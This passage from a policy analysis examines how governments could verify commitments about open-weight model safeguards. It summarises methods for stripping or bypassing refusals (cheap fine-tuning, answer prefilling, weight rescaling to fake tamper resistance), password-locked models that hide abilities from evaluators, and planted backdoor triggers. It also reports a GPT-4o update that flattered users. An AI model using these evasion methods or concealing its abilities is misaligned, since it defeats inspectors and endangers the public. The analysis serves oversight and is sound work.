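Rescaling removed the filtered model's apparent resistance on the training questions and more than half of it on new ones. Rosati and colleagues suggest that filtering may give little or no tamper resistance once testers account for rescaling. Their evidence is too thin for such a strong conclusion, because they ran each version only three times and their attack was much shorter than the original study's 10,000 steps. But they did show that the original study's step counts depend partly on how the developer happened to scale the weights.

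The last row of the table is more worrying for an inspector. After rescaling, the unfiltered model looked slightly more resistant on new questions than the filtered one, even though it had learned all the dangerous biology in its training text. A developer who knew that a rival would count training steps could rescale a model to pass without filtering anything. Rescaling takes one pass through part of the file and no training, so an inspector can try it before attacking. An agreement should also state effort in money or computing time, including any preparation, because a step count is easy to manipulate.

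### How cheap removal has become

Ordinary refusal training has been cheap to remove for years. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, October 2023) reported removing the refusals from Meta's 70-billion-parameter model with one graphics processor and a budget under $200. The altered model refused about 1 percent of harmful requests and kept its general abilities. *Badllama 3* (Volkov, July 2024) reported doing the same to the next 70-billion-parameter Llama in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. Volkov estimates that removal took hundreds of hours of processor time in 2022, tens of hours in 2023 and minutes in 2024.

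These figures cover only the final run. They leave out the researchers' salaries and the failed attempts to find settings that worked. They are right for someone who follows a published method, but far too low for someone who has to develop one. An inspector should report a figure for each case, because a state's promise about its safeguards might hold against amateurs only until an expert publishes a method for removing them.

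The largest models are harder to alter. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that running and fine-tuning them takes a lot of computing power and technical skill, which limits this kind of misuse mainly to well-resourced groups. Their framework comes from Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, and Concordia AI, the Chinese safety organisation that tested DeepSeek V4 Pro.

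That protection disappears if the safeguards can be bypassed without altering the weights. In November 2026, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine tested Kimi K3.1 Pro, a very large new model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI (*A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*). When they asked directly for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, the model complied 0.3 percent of the time. When they began its answer for it with the same short text each time, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4 percent of requests. Removing this safeguard takes almost no more effort than running the model.

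This result also shows a gap in the second commitment, that refusals survive tampering up to a stated effort. Writing the start of a model's answer doesn't count as tampering, because it leaves the model itself unchanged. Moonshot's model might therefore meet the commitment by withstanding $10,000 worth of fine-tuning, even though anyone with a copy could get past its refusals with a few lines of text. The commitment should cover anything that a person who holds the weights can do, including writing the start of the model's answer.

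The tests described here aren't fully independent of one another. Kellin Pelrine of the research group FAR.AI is an author of *TamperBench*, the Kimi test and the review by Casper and colleagues, and Casper also worked on *TamperBench*. A Chinese official might reasonably want an independent check, and a laboratory in Beijing could rerun *TamperBench*'s attacks itself because the code and the tested models are public.

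Most misusers need less effort than any of these tests suggest, because once one person has removed a model's safeguards and shared the result, others only have to find the copy and run it. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, tested several models for terrorist misuse in 2026 and found an "almost complete absence of guardrails" on open models that others had already stripped of safeguards.

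### Worst-case testing by the developer

A developer can run these attacks on its own model before release to find out how dangerous others could make it. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues call the method malicious fine-tuning. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could train gpt-oss much further but couldn't build an equally good model from scratch.

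The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

This kind of test is most useful for the third commitment, that a model lacks stated knowledge or abilities. On a set of long questions about creating biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After the malicious fine-tuning, it scored above the human experts' baseline of roughly 20 percent. An inspector who tested only the released model could therefore have mistaken its refusals for a lack of knowledge.

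Wallace and colleagues compared the altered gpt-oss model's scores with those of o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below its "High" danger threshold. For biology, "High" means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. On the company's own biology tests, the altered gpt-oss was one point better than o3 on one and worse on the others. It never beat o3 in hacking, and neither model could get through the simulated networks without hints. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach "High" in either field.

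These results come from particular attacks, so they can't prove that the model lacks an ability. Wallace and colleagues admit that they may not have brought out the model's full abilities. Their training sets were small, their tools were fairly basic, and they didn't try training the model on the documents that the company had filtered out. They were also testing their own employer's product shortly before the company decided whether to release it. That decision may have been right, but a foreign government would want a test by people who had nothing to gain from a reassuring result.

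A foreign government can run that test itself once the weights are public. It would need a lot of money and people who are good at training models. OpenAI also had the advantage of using its own training software. A budget in the millions is small for a government but too large to spend on every release, so it would make sense to reserve full worst-case tests for models whose scores on ordinary tests, with refusals removed, come close to the agreed limit.

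Few developers seem to do this kind of testing. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported fine-tuning it adversarially before release. There are signs of agreement that more developers should do so. Tse and colleagues want developers to treat such tests as necessary before an open release, and to judge an open model by what a well-resourced actor could get it to do. They also cite evidence that the gap between a model's dangerous abilities with and without safeguards grows with model size. OpenAI has published a test of this kind and Z.ai has put its name to a document recommending them, so negotiators from either country could propose them without seeming to adopt the other side's idea.

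A recent claim by Moonshot shows where these tests are needed. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed hacking data before releasing the weights. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), Moonshot removed cyber-related material from both the training text and the practice environments used in later training, but kept general coding skills. The company says it does not want its open models to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

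The FAR.AI result doesn't contradict this, because a model can agree to help with a cyberattack and still be bad at it. To test Moonshot's claim, an inspector would have to get past the refusals, fine-tune the model on hacking tasks, give it good tools and compare it with the strongest models available elsewhere. If a modest amount of training made it better at hacking than all of them, the company would have missed its aim. If the model still performed poorly, that would support the claim, though a better-trained attacker might get more out of it.

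### Writing an effort threshold into a treaty

A clause for the second commitment might read:

> On the day of release, no publicly known method using public tools and data and less than $10,000 of computing makes the model answer more than 5 percent of the agreed harmful requests without reducing its score on the agreed ability tests by more than 10 percent.

Limiting the test to "publicly known" techniques prevents a government from accusing its rival on the basis of a secret technique the developer had no chance to test. It also leaves out techniques that criminals keep to themselves. Limiting it to "public data" keeps an inspector from using a private library of weapons research against a filtered model. The $10,000 covers only the final run, not the search for good settings, because people who copy a published method don't have to repeat the search.

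The clause also has to assume some level of skill. Tse and colleagues describe four kinds of actor that negotiators could use:

- ordinary users, who leave the weights alone and rely on published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools
- skilled developers, who can fine-tune or edit a model on a single machine
- professional teams, who can do full fine-tuning and build tools around the model
- well-resourced actors, with skills, data and computing power comparable to a developer's

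Kimi K3.1 Pro would not meet even a promise that ordinary users can't remove its safeguards, and no model in *TamperBench* would meet one that covered skilled developers. If the two governments wanted a clause that their companies could obey soon, they could start with accidental damage. Fine-tuning on harmless text also weakened safeguards in *TamperBench*, so a promise that ordinary business use won't remove a model's refusals would have some value, though it would do nothing to stop a criminal.

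Even if defences improved enough for a model to meet the $10,000 clause at release, it would meet it only for a limited time, because the published file stays the same while attacks get cheaper. If the cheapest known attack costs *C* at release, the threshold is *T* and the cost falls by a factor of *f* each year, the attack drops below the threshold after log(*C*/*T*) / log(*f*) years.

| Cheapest known attack at release | If costs halve each year | If costs fall tenfold each year | If costs fall as fast as the Llama figures |
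|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 1 year | 4 months | 6 weeks |
| $100,000 | 3.3 years | 1 year | 5 months |
| $1 million | 6.6 years | 2 years | 9 months |

The last column uses the fall in cost from $200 to $2.50 between October 2023 and July 2024, a factor of 80 in about nine months. This rate is only a rough guide, because both figures are upper limits and the two models came from different generations. Costs may also fall more slowly for models designed to resist tampering. But even at the slowest rate in the table, a model that passed at twice the threshold would fall below it within a year.

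If the clause applied for as long as people used the model, an honest developer could break it without doing anything and would have no way to recall the file, so the draft specifies the day of release. An inspector who finds an easy method two years later would have to show that it was public on that day. The date of a paper or forum post can usually settle this. A result obtained with a newer method would not be evidence of cheating.

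Fixing the date is fair to the developer but doesn't protect the public from later attacks. The governments could partly make up for this by reviewing the list of known methods every few months and requiring each new release to withstand the current list. The dollar figure would need the same review, since $10,000 buys more computing each year. Older models would still become easier to strip of their safeguards, and the treaty could do nothing about the copies people already had.

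## Checking training data, earlier tests and hidden behaviour

The fourth commitment is that the developer filtered its training data and ran stated tests before release. Both would have happened on the developer's own computers, whereas the tampering clause concerns a file that anyone can examine. Published weights include no list of training documents or test log, but an inspector can still get some evidence about the training data by fine-tuning the model and measuring how fast it learns.

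### What relearning speed reveals

Knowledge that a developer has only suppressed tends to return after a little fine-tuning, as it did in *Deep Ignorance*, while a model that never had the knowledge must learn it from scratch. If a model needs a lot of fine-tuning before it can answer questions on the removed topic, that is indirect evidence that the developer filtered the topic out of the training data.

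An inspector needs a comparison to judge whether a model learns slowly. The ideal one is the same model trained on unfiltered text, but only the developer could make that, and it probably never did. The inspector has to use other open models of similar size and ability, which may learn at different speeds for reasons unrelated to filtering.

An inspector can also test whether fine-tuning recovers knowledge the model already had or adds new knowledge. Suppose they have 1,000 questions about dangerous biology, and no answer gives away another. They fine-tune the model on the answers to 500 and then test it on the other 500. The fine-tuning didn't include those answers, so a large improvement suggests that the model already contained that knowledge. Some improvement will come from adapting to the style of question, and the inspector can measure how much by running the same test on a model that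 certainly lacks the knowledge.

In the short fine-tuning test by Rosati and colleagues, the filtered model scored about 15 points lower than the unfiltered one on new questions. With 500 questions, a gap that size would be nearly five times its standard error, so it would be unlikely to arise by chance. Deliberate manipulation would be a more likely cause, because a developer can rescale an unfiltered model to make it learn slowly. Training a model to resist fine-tuning could also make it relearn slowly, even if nothing had been removed from its training data.

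Fast relearning can make an honest developer appear to have cheated. Harack and colleagues warn that a model might work out dangerous ideas from widely known science even if its training data contained nothing objectionable. A newer model may also learn more from each example than the older models the inspector compares it with.

Slow relearning is weaker evidence that a developer filtered its training data if the developer expected the test. In a hypothetical case, 90 percent of filtered models relearn slowly, but only 20 percent of unfiltered ones do. Slow relearning then multiplies the odds of filtering by 4.5. If cheating developers start rescaling their models, and 80 percent of unfiltered models become slow to relearn, the same result multiplies the odds by only about 1.1. Real percentages would have to come from trials on many models with known training data. For now, an official should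 treat slow relearning as only weak support for a claim of filtering.

### Private versions without safeguards

A rival state also can't tell from the weights whether the developer has a private version without refusals. The developer almost certainly had one before refusal training, and it may have made another for testing, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. A promise that no such version exists would usually be false, and keeping it would rule out the worst-case testing that developers ought to do.

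States have little reason to verify this, because once the weights are public, an inspector or a criminal can strip out the refusals and have an unguarded version too.

The exception is a developer that publishes a filtered model and keeps an unfiltered one on its own servers. Outsiders can't cheaply recreate the unfiltered model, so a thief who copied it would defeat the purpose of the filter. Negotiators could ask the developer to restrict access to the unfiltered model. Harack and colleagues suggest keeping every copy of a model in a few secure locations, where inspectors can verify that nobody modifies it in a forbidden way. A developer could do that for an unpublished model but not for one it has released.

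### Oversight, proof and infrastructure

An inspector needs evidence from the developer's side to learn what happened before release. Shih and colleagues group the ways to get this evidence into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. They call these approaches complementary and say the individual mechanisms differ in maturity. The table draws on earlier research to show what each approach might involve.

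| Approach | What goes in | What comes out | What the host state reveals | How mature it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Access to staff, records and computers | An inspector's judgement or an insider's report | Possibly trade secrets, unless inspectors may report only a pass or a fail | Interviews and whistleblower programmes could start within a year |
| Proof | Hashes of the data, code and weights, and later a rerun or a mathematical proof | Evidence that a stated computation gave a stated result | The hashes, and perhaps the files themselves inside a sealed facility | Hashing is routine, but proofs covering a whole training run are still at the research stage |
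| Infrastructure | Trusted chips, network monitors, power meters and inspected buildings | Records of what the chips did | The location and equipment of its data centres, and some of their activity | Most of it needs between several months and five years of work |

Oversight, which includes whistleblower programmes and interviews, is the most familiar approach. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, Scher and Thiergart (2024) rate both as highly feasible within a year. Whistleblowers would need guarantees of asylum and a reporting channel the state can't monitor. Interviews would take place on neutral ground. People can also answer questions about loosely worded safety promises, which technical methods usually can't check.

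*Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that whether insiders report a violation depends on how many of them know about it and how loyal they are. Suppose each person who knows has a 2 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it is then 98 percent if 200 people know, but 18 percent if ten do. A secret project to train a large model might well involve hundreds of people, but a handful could skip a filter or delete a bad test result.

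Inspectors could examine a developer's records directly. Harack and colleagues imagine this happening in a neutral country, at a data centre that both sides have checked. An assessor there would read the developer's files and report only "complies" or "doesn't comply" for each judgement. Because the assessor would remember what they had read, they might then have to accept a ban on working for any government or major AI company for some years. In an extreme case, they might have to live in isolation, which Harack and colleagues consider unworkable in most situations.

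Microsoft and Huawei have set a milder precedent by letting governments examine their source code at tightly controlled sites. But a training dataset can be too large for anyone to read, so human inspectors would be more useful for checking test records and emails than for checking the data.

Domestic audits could be a first step. The United Nations brief on verification notes that the European Union, the United States and China all have laws or initiatives under which oversight bodies audit AI safety. A foreign government would still have to decide whether to believe the other country's auditors.

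Proof-based methods reduce the need to trust people. A developer can publish a hash of a secret file, known as a commitment, which reveals nothing useful about the contents but prevents the developer from substituting a different file later. The developer can then show that an agreed program, run on that file, gives a certain result. Lawfare describes the general method, in which one party runs the program on its private data and the other can confirm that the program, data and result are genuine without seeing the data.

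A zero-knowledge proof does this with mathematics alone, so the other party doesn't have to trust the computer that produced it. Such proofs are still hard to use at the scale of a large AI model. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* therefore proposes checking samples of the developer's records on computers with no outside connection, and keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback in case they mature. Harack and colleagues think dramatic progress on these proofs could make them the most practical method for many questions about AI.

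Infrastructure-based methods use evidence from equipment. Some AI chips already offer confidential computing, which runs a program in a protected part of the chip. The chip can hash the program and the model, then sign the hash with a secret key stored in its hardware. An inspector who trusts the key can confirm that a particular model ran there. Anyone who extracts the key can forge the signature, so Harack and colleagues also want inspections and continuous monitoring of the hardware. They warn that a competent state with unrestricted physical access to the hardware could defeat any control built into it.

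Other devices sit outside the chip. A network tap records the data that passes between chips, and a power meter helps an inspector estimate how much work the chips did. Harack and colleagues think such devices might take as little as several months of focused work to build and install, while adding new features to chips would take several years. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* expects that cheats could get around both until research has progressed substantially. Nobody has tested these systems against a determined state, so an official should plan around this more cautious estimate.

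### Proving that a developer applied a filter

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* lists claims that verification tools might check, including the claim that training is using the agreed code and data. Amodo builds such tools, so it stands to gain if governments want them, but it acknowledges that it needs governments to say which claims matter most.

Suppose a developer promises that it ran an agreed filter, *F*, on its raw dataset, *D*, and trained its model on the result, *D*′. Both governments have access to a sealed data centre that they have inspected together. The check could work like this:

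1. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of *D*, *F* and *D*′.
2. It later copies the three files into the sealed data centre, where the computers confirm that they match the hashes.
3. The computers run *F* on *D* and compare the output with *D*′.
4. The data centre reports a pass or a fail and erases the files.

The inspectors should run the filter on the whole dataset, because a small sample could easily miss dangerous papers. If the developer slipped 1,000 of them back into a collection of 100 million documents, a random sample of 3,000 would have only a 3 percent chance of including one. A complete check may be practical, since filtering takes far less computing power than training.

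A pass proves to the other government that *F*, applied to *D*, produces *D*′, without showing it any of the documents. But the check would also pass if the developer had trained the model on *D*′ plus 1,000 virology papers from another disk.

To rule out extra training data, the inspectors have to connect *D*′ to the finished weights. Harack and colleagues describe a form of evidence for this connection called a proof of training, based on work by Yonadav Shavit. The developer saves copies of the weights at regular points during training and records the data used between them. An inspector loads one copy, repeats the next part of the training with the recorded data, and checks that the result closely matches the next copy. The match may not be exact because AI chips introduce small random differences.

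An open release makes part of this easier, because the last saved copy has to match the file that everyone can download. The inspector must also check the starting weights, because the rest of the record could be genuine even if the developer had already trained those weights on the dangerous papers. Harack and colleagues therefore suggest requiring the starting weights to come from a source of random numbers that inspectors can verify.

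Repeating all of the training would cost as much as building the model, so inspectors would probably repeat only some of it. Suppose they divide the training into 1,000 equal parts and repeat ten at random. They would have a 65 percent chance of picking at least one part with extra papers if the developer had spread the papers over 100 parts, but only a 1 percent chance if it had put them all in one. Even one part could hold more text, as a share of the training data, than the longest *Deep Ignorance* attacks used. Since a model may forget what it learned early on, a cheating developer would probably add the papers near the end, so the inspectors should always repeat the last few parts as well as the random ones.

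Even a complete rerun of the training might not rule out that the model has the dangerous knowledge. Another model that knows the biology could write training text that conveys it without triggering the filter. Harack and colleagues think tracing the origin of all training data is probably infeasible, because it would require tracking everything that all large models produce. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists detecting data designed to fool a partial rerun as an unsolved problem.

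Even a complete and honest proof would not show whether the filter worked well, as gpt-oss illustrates. Inspectors would still need to test the finished model. If those tests were convincing on their own, the other government would have little reason to ask for the proof.

### Proving that earlier tests took place

Developers publish safety reports with new models. Audrey Tang, who helped set up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center, writes in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (2026) that outsiders reading these reports can't confirm that the developer tested the same system they are using, or that the record of the tests is complete.

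The developer of an open model can fix the first problem by putting the hash of the tested file in its report, so that anyone can compare it with the hash of the download. A mismatch doesn't necessarily mean the developer cheated. Scher and Thiergart note that developers often change a model between outside tests and release. In that case, the developer would need a secure record of the changes to show that the two versions differ only slightly.

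It is much harder to show that the developer left nothing out. The developer could register each test before running it by publishing a hash of the plan, and would then have to explain any registered test whose results never appeared. But it could still run an unregistered test and delete the result if it disliked it. Such a test might need only a few chips for an afternoon, which is far too little for data-centre monitoring to detect. An insider might be the only source of evidence.

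Scher and Thiergart think self-reported results provide very little confidence on their own, so another government can and should repeat the tests that the developer reports. A successful repeat shows that the result is right, but not that the developer had it before deciding to publish the model. The developer could show the timing by publishing a hash of the report before the release date.

Negotiators could avoid much of this trouble by having a state promise that its developers will publish the results of named tests, with the settings and the file's hash, on the day of release. This would replace the promise that they ran certain tests at some point. An inspector could check every part of the new promise from public material. The state would no longer promise that its developers had hidden no other tests, but inspectors had little hope of verifying that anyway.

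### What the main proposals assume about a cheating state

Proposals for verifying AI agreements are useful to an official only if they assume a realistic opponent. The table compares the Oxford Martin report by Harack and colleagues, the six-layer proposal in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, and MIRI's survey.

| Proposal | What it assumes about the cheat | What it mainly covers | Small-scale fine-tuning |
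|---|---|---|---|
| Harack and colleagues | A capable state that can spread training over many small sites and benefits from rapid improvements in algorithms | Rules on AI development and use in data centres | Nearly impossible to govern fully if the weights are widely available |
| *Verifying International Agreements on AI* | A state determined to conceal violations | Projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months | Outside its scope |
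| Scher and Thiergart | A well-resourced state willing to spend heavily on cheating | The location of AI chips, large training runs and the authenticity of tests | A possible source of risk, but not the focus |

All three take cheating seriously and reach fairly similar conclusions about timing. Harack and colleagues judge that states can't yet verify rules on computation in data centres, but could within five years if they made a serious effort. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six layers of checks: features built into chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. It offers plausible answers to every problem it identifies, but many of the technologies haven't been built yet or tested against attack. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about an urgent agreement because they think inspectors with physical access could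 often make up for missing technology, although a rival government would have to let them in.

This is not agreement among three independent teams, because Aaron Scher, a co-author of the MIRI survey, and Miles Brundage, a co-author of the six-layer proposal, both contributed to the Oxford Martin report.

Combining methods is sound if the methods are independent. Harack and colleagues give the example of a cheat with a 20 percent chance of evading one check and a 5 percent chance of evading another, which leaves a 1 percent chance of evading both. A state that could silence its engineers and tamper with its data centres would have a higher chance of evading both, because the same security service might defeat each check.

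None of the proposals offers a way to control fine-tuning outside large data centres. This makes sense because they mainly concern the development and use of the most powerful systems, but it is a serious limit for safeguards on open models, since someone can train a model to stop refusing requests with a few chips or even one.

Hardware checks are particularly weak against small violations. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes fitting AI chips with a secure processor that can prove what the chip has done. One safeguard is to take apart or closely test one in every 1,000 finished devices. This would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one sabotaged device if a state had sabotaged 1,000 of them, but only a 0.5 percent chance if it had sabotaged five. Aarne and Petrie say that compromising a few chips would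 be enough to break rules on fine-tuning, and they expect malicious actors could still get small amounts of unregistered computing power.

These methods would be more useful for the commitment on data filtering, because training a large model from scratch takes many chips for a long time. However, the number of chips needed is falling. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, so a model that needed 10,000 chips in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 of the same chips in 2024. A monitoring system limited to the largest projects would gradually miss more of the models that matter.

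### Concealed abilities

On 20 November 2026, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open models. They found that the behaviour and security of these models can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". They also worry that companies can adapt and rename a downloaded model, so its behaviour may end up in products whose buyers don't know where the model came from.

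Harack and colleagues describe a model that can defeat an ordinary evaluation by performing badly unless the prompt contains a password. A developer might use such a model to get around the fifth commitment, which limits the release of powerful models. It could publish a model that scored below the threshold and then sell the password to customers. With many customers the password would probably leak soon, but the model would already be widely copied by then.

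If testers have a model's weights and know what hidden ability they are looking for, a good method is to fine-tune the model on examples of the task and see whether it suddenly improves. In experiments that Scher and Thiergart cite, Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues found in 2024 that a few good demonstrations were often enough to unlock a password-protected skill. This is encouraging, but the researchers had made the locks with ordinary training, and a state that expected this test would try to build stronger locks.

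Harack and colleagues doubt that testers can rely on the method against such an opponent. If the lock were good enough, the model might show no trace of the ability without the password, so fine-tuning would have nothing to build on. They are unsure whether even skilled people with full access to the training data, algorithm and weights would catch the deception. They ran no experiments on this, so their report doesn't show that an undetectable lock is possible. Scher and Thiergart also think testers may never be able to prove that they have brought out everything a sufficiently advanced model can do.

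An inspector can also check whether a model is suspiciously weak. Harack and colleagues suggest using the developer's training algorithm to build small models from known data, and measuring how quickly ability grows with size. If the published model performs much worse than that trend predicts, something may be hidden in it. The developer would have to share its algorithm, at least inside a sealed facility, and the algorithm may be its most valuable secret.

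A less demanding version of this check uses only public models. An inspector could test whether a model is much worse at hacking than its general programming ability would suggest. Such a gap could be a sign of hidden skills, but genuine filtering of the training data would also produce it. Moonshot says it deliberately weakened the hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a low score could mean either that the company told the truth or that it hid the skills. The inspector would have to fine-tune the model to find out which.

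Tamper resistance makes hidden abilities harder to find. Harack and colleagues point out that if a developer made a model nobody could fine-tune, testers would lose their main tool for bringing out those abilities. A state that kept the second commitment very well would therefore make the third, that the model lacks stated knowledge or abilities, harder to check. The developer could let inspectors fine-tune an earlier version from before it added the resistance, but the inspectors would need to repeat the later training to confirm that this version became the published one.

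### Planted triggers

A planted trigger, or backdoor, is an input that makes a model behave in a way its developer or someone else has secretly trained into it. For example, the model might write insecure code whenever a certain company's name appears but behave normally otherwise, so ordinary testing would almost certainly miss the problem.

Guessing a trigger is impractical if it is even moderately long. A model that recognises 100,000 different tokens has 10^25 possible sequences of five, and checking them all at a million per second would take about 300 billion years. Testers with access to the weights can search more efficiently by calculating which changes to a prompt make a particular output more likely, but they have to choose that output in advance. They could reasonably search for a phrase that switches off refusals, but not for one that triggers a behaviour they haven't anticipated.

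No method in these proposals lets an inspector certify that a large model has no trigger. A government can run the searches it knows, examine the model's internal activity and keep the model away from sensitive systems. If it finds nothing, it can rule out the kinds of trigger it searched for, provided the same searches detect triggers it planted in similar models.

Finding a trigger would be strong evidence of a fault in the file but weaker evidence of who caused it. The inspector should first compare the file's hash with that of the official release, because anyone can alter an open model and upload it again. If the official release has the trigger too, someone might have placed poisoned text on a website that the developer later used for training. A government would need other evidence, such as training records or an insider's testimony, to accuse the rival state of planting the trigger.

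A secret phrase that turns off refusals would add little to the risk of misuse, because criminals can remove an open model's safeguards themselves. The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee say that a user can strip them from the latest Z.ai model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Hidden triggers that harm a model's own users are a more serious worry, but none of the six candidate commitments covers them.

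## Release thresholds, advance notice and copies already in circulation

A state breaks commitment 5 if it lets a developer openly release a model above the agreed capability threshold. The release can't be secret, and a rival can start testing the weights the same day, but detecting the breach doesn't undo it. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI models. In April 2025, the company restored the earlier version of its closed model GPT-4o after outside testers found that an update flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It had no such option with its open model gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month.

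At that rate, if a rival needed ten days to show that a model was over the threshold, the model would already have been downloaded about a million times. Many of those would be repeat downloads, but a criminal group needs only one copy. To prevent harm, testers have to finish before the weights are released, so they need access to the model before its developer publishes it. Commitment 5 therefore loses much of the advantage of open models, which is that a rival can test them without asking the developer.

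### Eleven days with Kimi K3

In July 2026, British and American testers had a brief chance to examine Kimi K3, a Chinese model, before its weights were due to be published. Moonshot AI launched the model as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights within 11 days. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Wire China (2026), and within a day it had overtaken Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a closely watched leaderboard for coding web interfaces.

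| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Moonshot launches Kimi K3 as a hosted service |
| 23 July | UK AISI and CAISI publish a joint assessment |
| 27 July | Last day of Moonshot's planned window for releasing the weights |
| 12 August | The two institutes update their assessment |

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports two tests. One was ExploitBench, a set of 41 browser flaws that CAISI had also used on GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice on the target. The strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

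The other test was the 32-step attack on a simulated company network that UK AISI had used to compare open and closed models. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Four publicly released closed models had already done this, and the best of them succeeded in six or seven attempts out of ten. The institutes conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

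Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either kind of task. Any filters Moonshot may have been running on its service at the time also failed to stop the work.

The institutes ran only some of their cyber tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup". They had to estimate the model's overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, so the margin of error is wider than for the other models. The published results don't cover biology or fine-tuning.

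Some gaps are unavoidable when testers have access only to a hosted model. They can send it requests, connect it to tools and count how often it refuses, but they can't change its weights to measure how much tampering its safeguards would survive. They also can't tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a filter that downloaders won't have, or confirm that the developer will publish the same version they tested.

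The hosted period was therefore most useful for commitment 5, because it showed that Kimi K3 had at least a certain level of ability. The results came out four days before Moonshot's window ended, but no agreement obliged Moonshot to wait for or respond to them.

### What a formal notice period would add

Moonshot chose to launch its service before releasing the weights. American testers examined GLM-5.2's weights within 22 days of their release and published the results after 31 days. If an assessment like that has to finish before the weights are released, a gap of 11 days is too short and one of 30 days is about right.

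An order that President Trump signed in June already lets the US government access certain models within the 30 days before release, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report from 新华网, China's state news agency. The United States and China could agree to give each other 30 days' notice for open models near the threshold.

To be useful, the notice would have to come with more than a release date, such as the hash of the file the developer intends to publish, the developer's own test results, and access to the model without filters. To test how well the safeguards resist tampering, the rival would also need to fine-tune the model, either through the developer's service or on a copy of the weights.

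Each side would have reasons to refuse this. A developer wouldn't want to hand a valuable unpublished model to a foreign government, which might copy it or pass it to a competitor. The testers wouldn't want to send secret questions about biological weapons to a foreign company's servers. A jointly inspected data centre in a neutral country could solve both problems, but the two governments would have to build it first. Until then, they could probably arrange no more than unfiltered access to a hosted model, using questions that aren't secret.

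A notice period would also cost the developer money, since an open model's lead over its competitors may last only a few months. Negotiators could limit the cost by requiring notice only for models that score close to the threshold.

A rival given advance notice of a release couldn't block it. A government that had promised only notice could receive a worrying test result and still release the model on schedule without breaking its promise. But if testers found that the model could exploit a certain kind of flaw, software companies could use the notice period to begin repairs before criminals had the weights.

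The hosted period can also be part of a staged release, in which the developer gives partial access before publishing the weights. Casper and colleagues explain that this lets developers watch for unexpected uses and change their plans while they still can. A rival could easily verify a staged release with a fixed minimum length, because the service's launch and the publication of the weights are both public.

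### Deciding whether a model is over the threshold

Two governments could accept every number in the Kimi K3 assessment and still disagree about whether the model was too capable to release. The table applies six thresholds that negotiators might choose.

| Possible threshold | Kimi K3's result | Over the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Scores 30% on ExploitBench | 32% | Yes, narrowly |
| Runs code of the attacker's choice on any ExploitBench target | 0 of 41 | No |
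| Completes the network attack at least once in ten attempts | 1 of 10 | Yes |
| Completes the network attack in at least half its attempts | 1 of 10 | No |
| Matches the strongest existing open model | Ahead of GLM-5.2 on both tests | Yes |
| Matches the leading closed models | Well behind on both tests | No |

The ExploitBench threshold is fragile because the benchmark has only 41 tasks. If each task were pass or fail, a score of 32 percent would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20 to 47 percent. ExploitBench gives partial credit, which probably narrows the range, but not enough to distinguish 32 percent from 30. Small differences in testing also affect scores. GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent on ExploitBench in CAISI's own assessment and 24 percent in the joint one, so it would have been below a 22 percent threshold in one American government publication and above it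 in another.

Counting completed attacks has a similar weakness. A model that succeeds in 10 percent of attempts has a 35 percent chance of failing ten times in a row, and testers would wrongly pass it. With 30 attempts, the chance falls to 4 percent. The result also depends on how many tokens the model may use. The institutes stopped each attempt after 100 million tokens, and a richer attacker could allow more. An agreement would have to fix both the number of attempts and the token limit for each.

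The most robust threshold in the table is the ability to run code of the attacker's choice, since Kimi K3 never managed it and the strongest models did so about half the time. Negotiators should look for tests like this one, where the gap between models is so large that a few points of error don't change the result. Even then, a developer might hide a model's abilities from the testers.

### DeepSeek's own threshold

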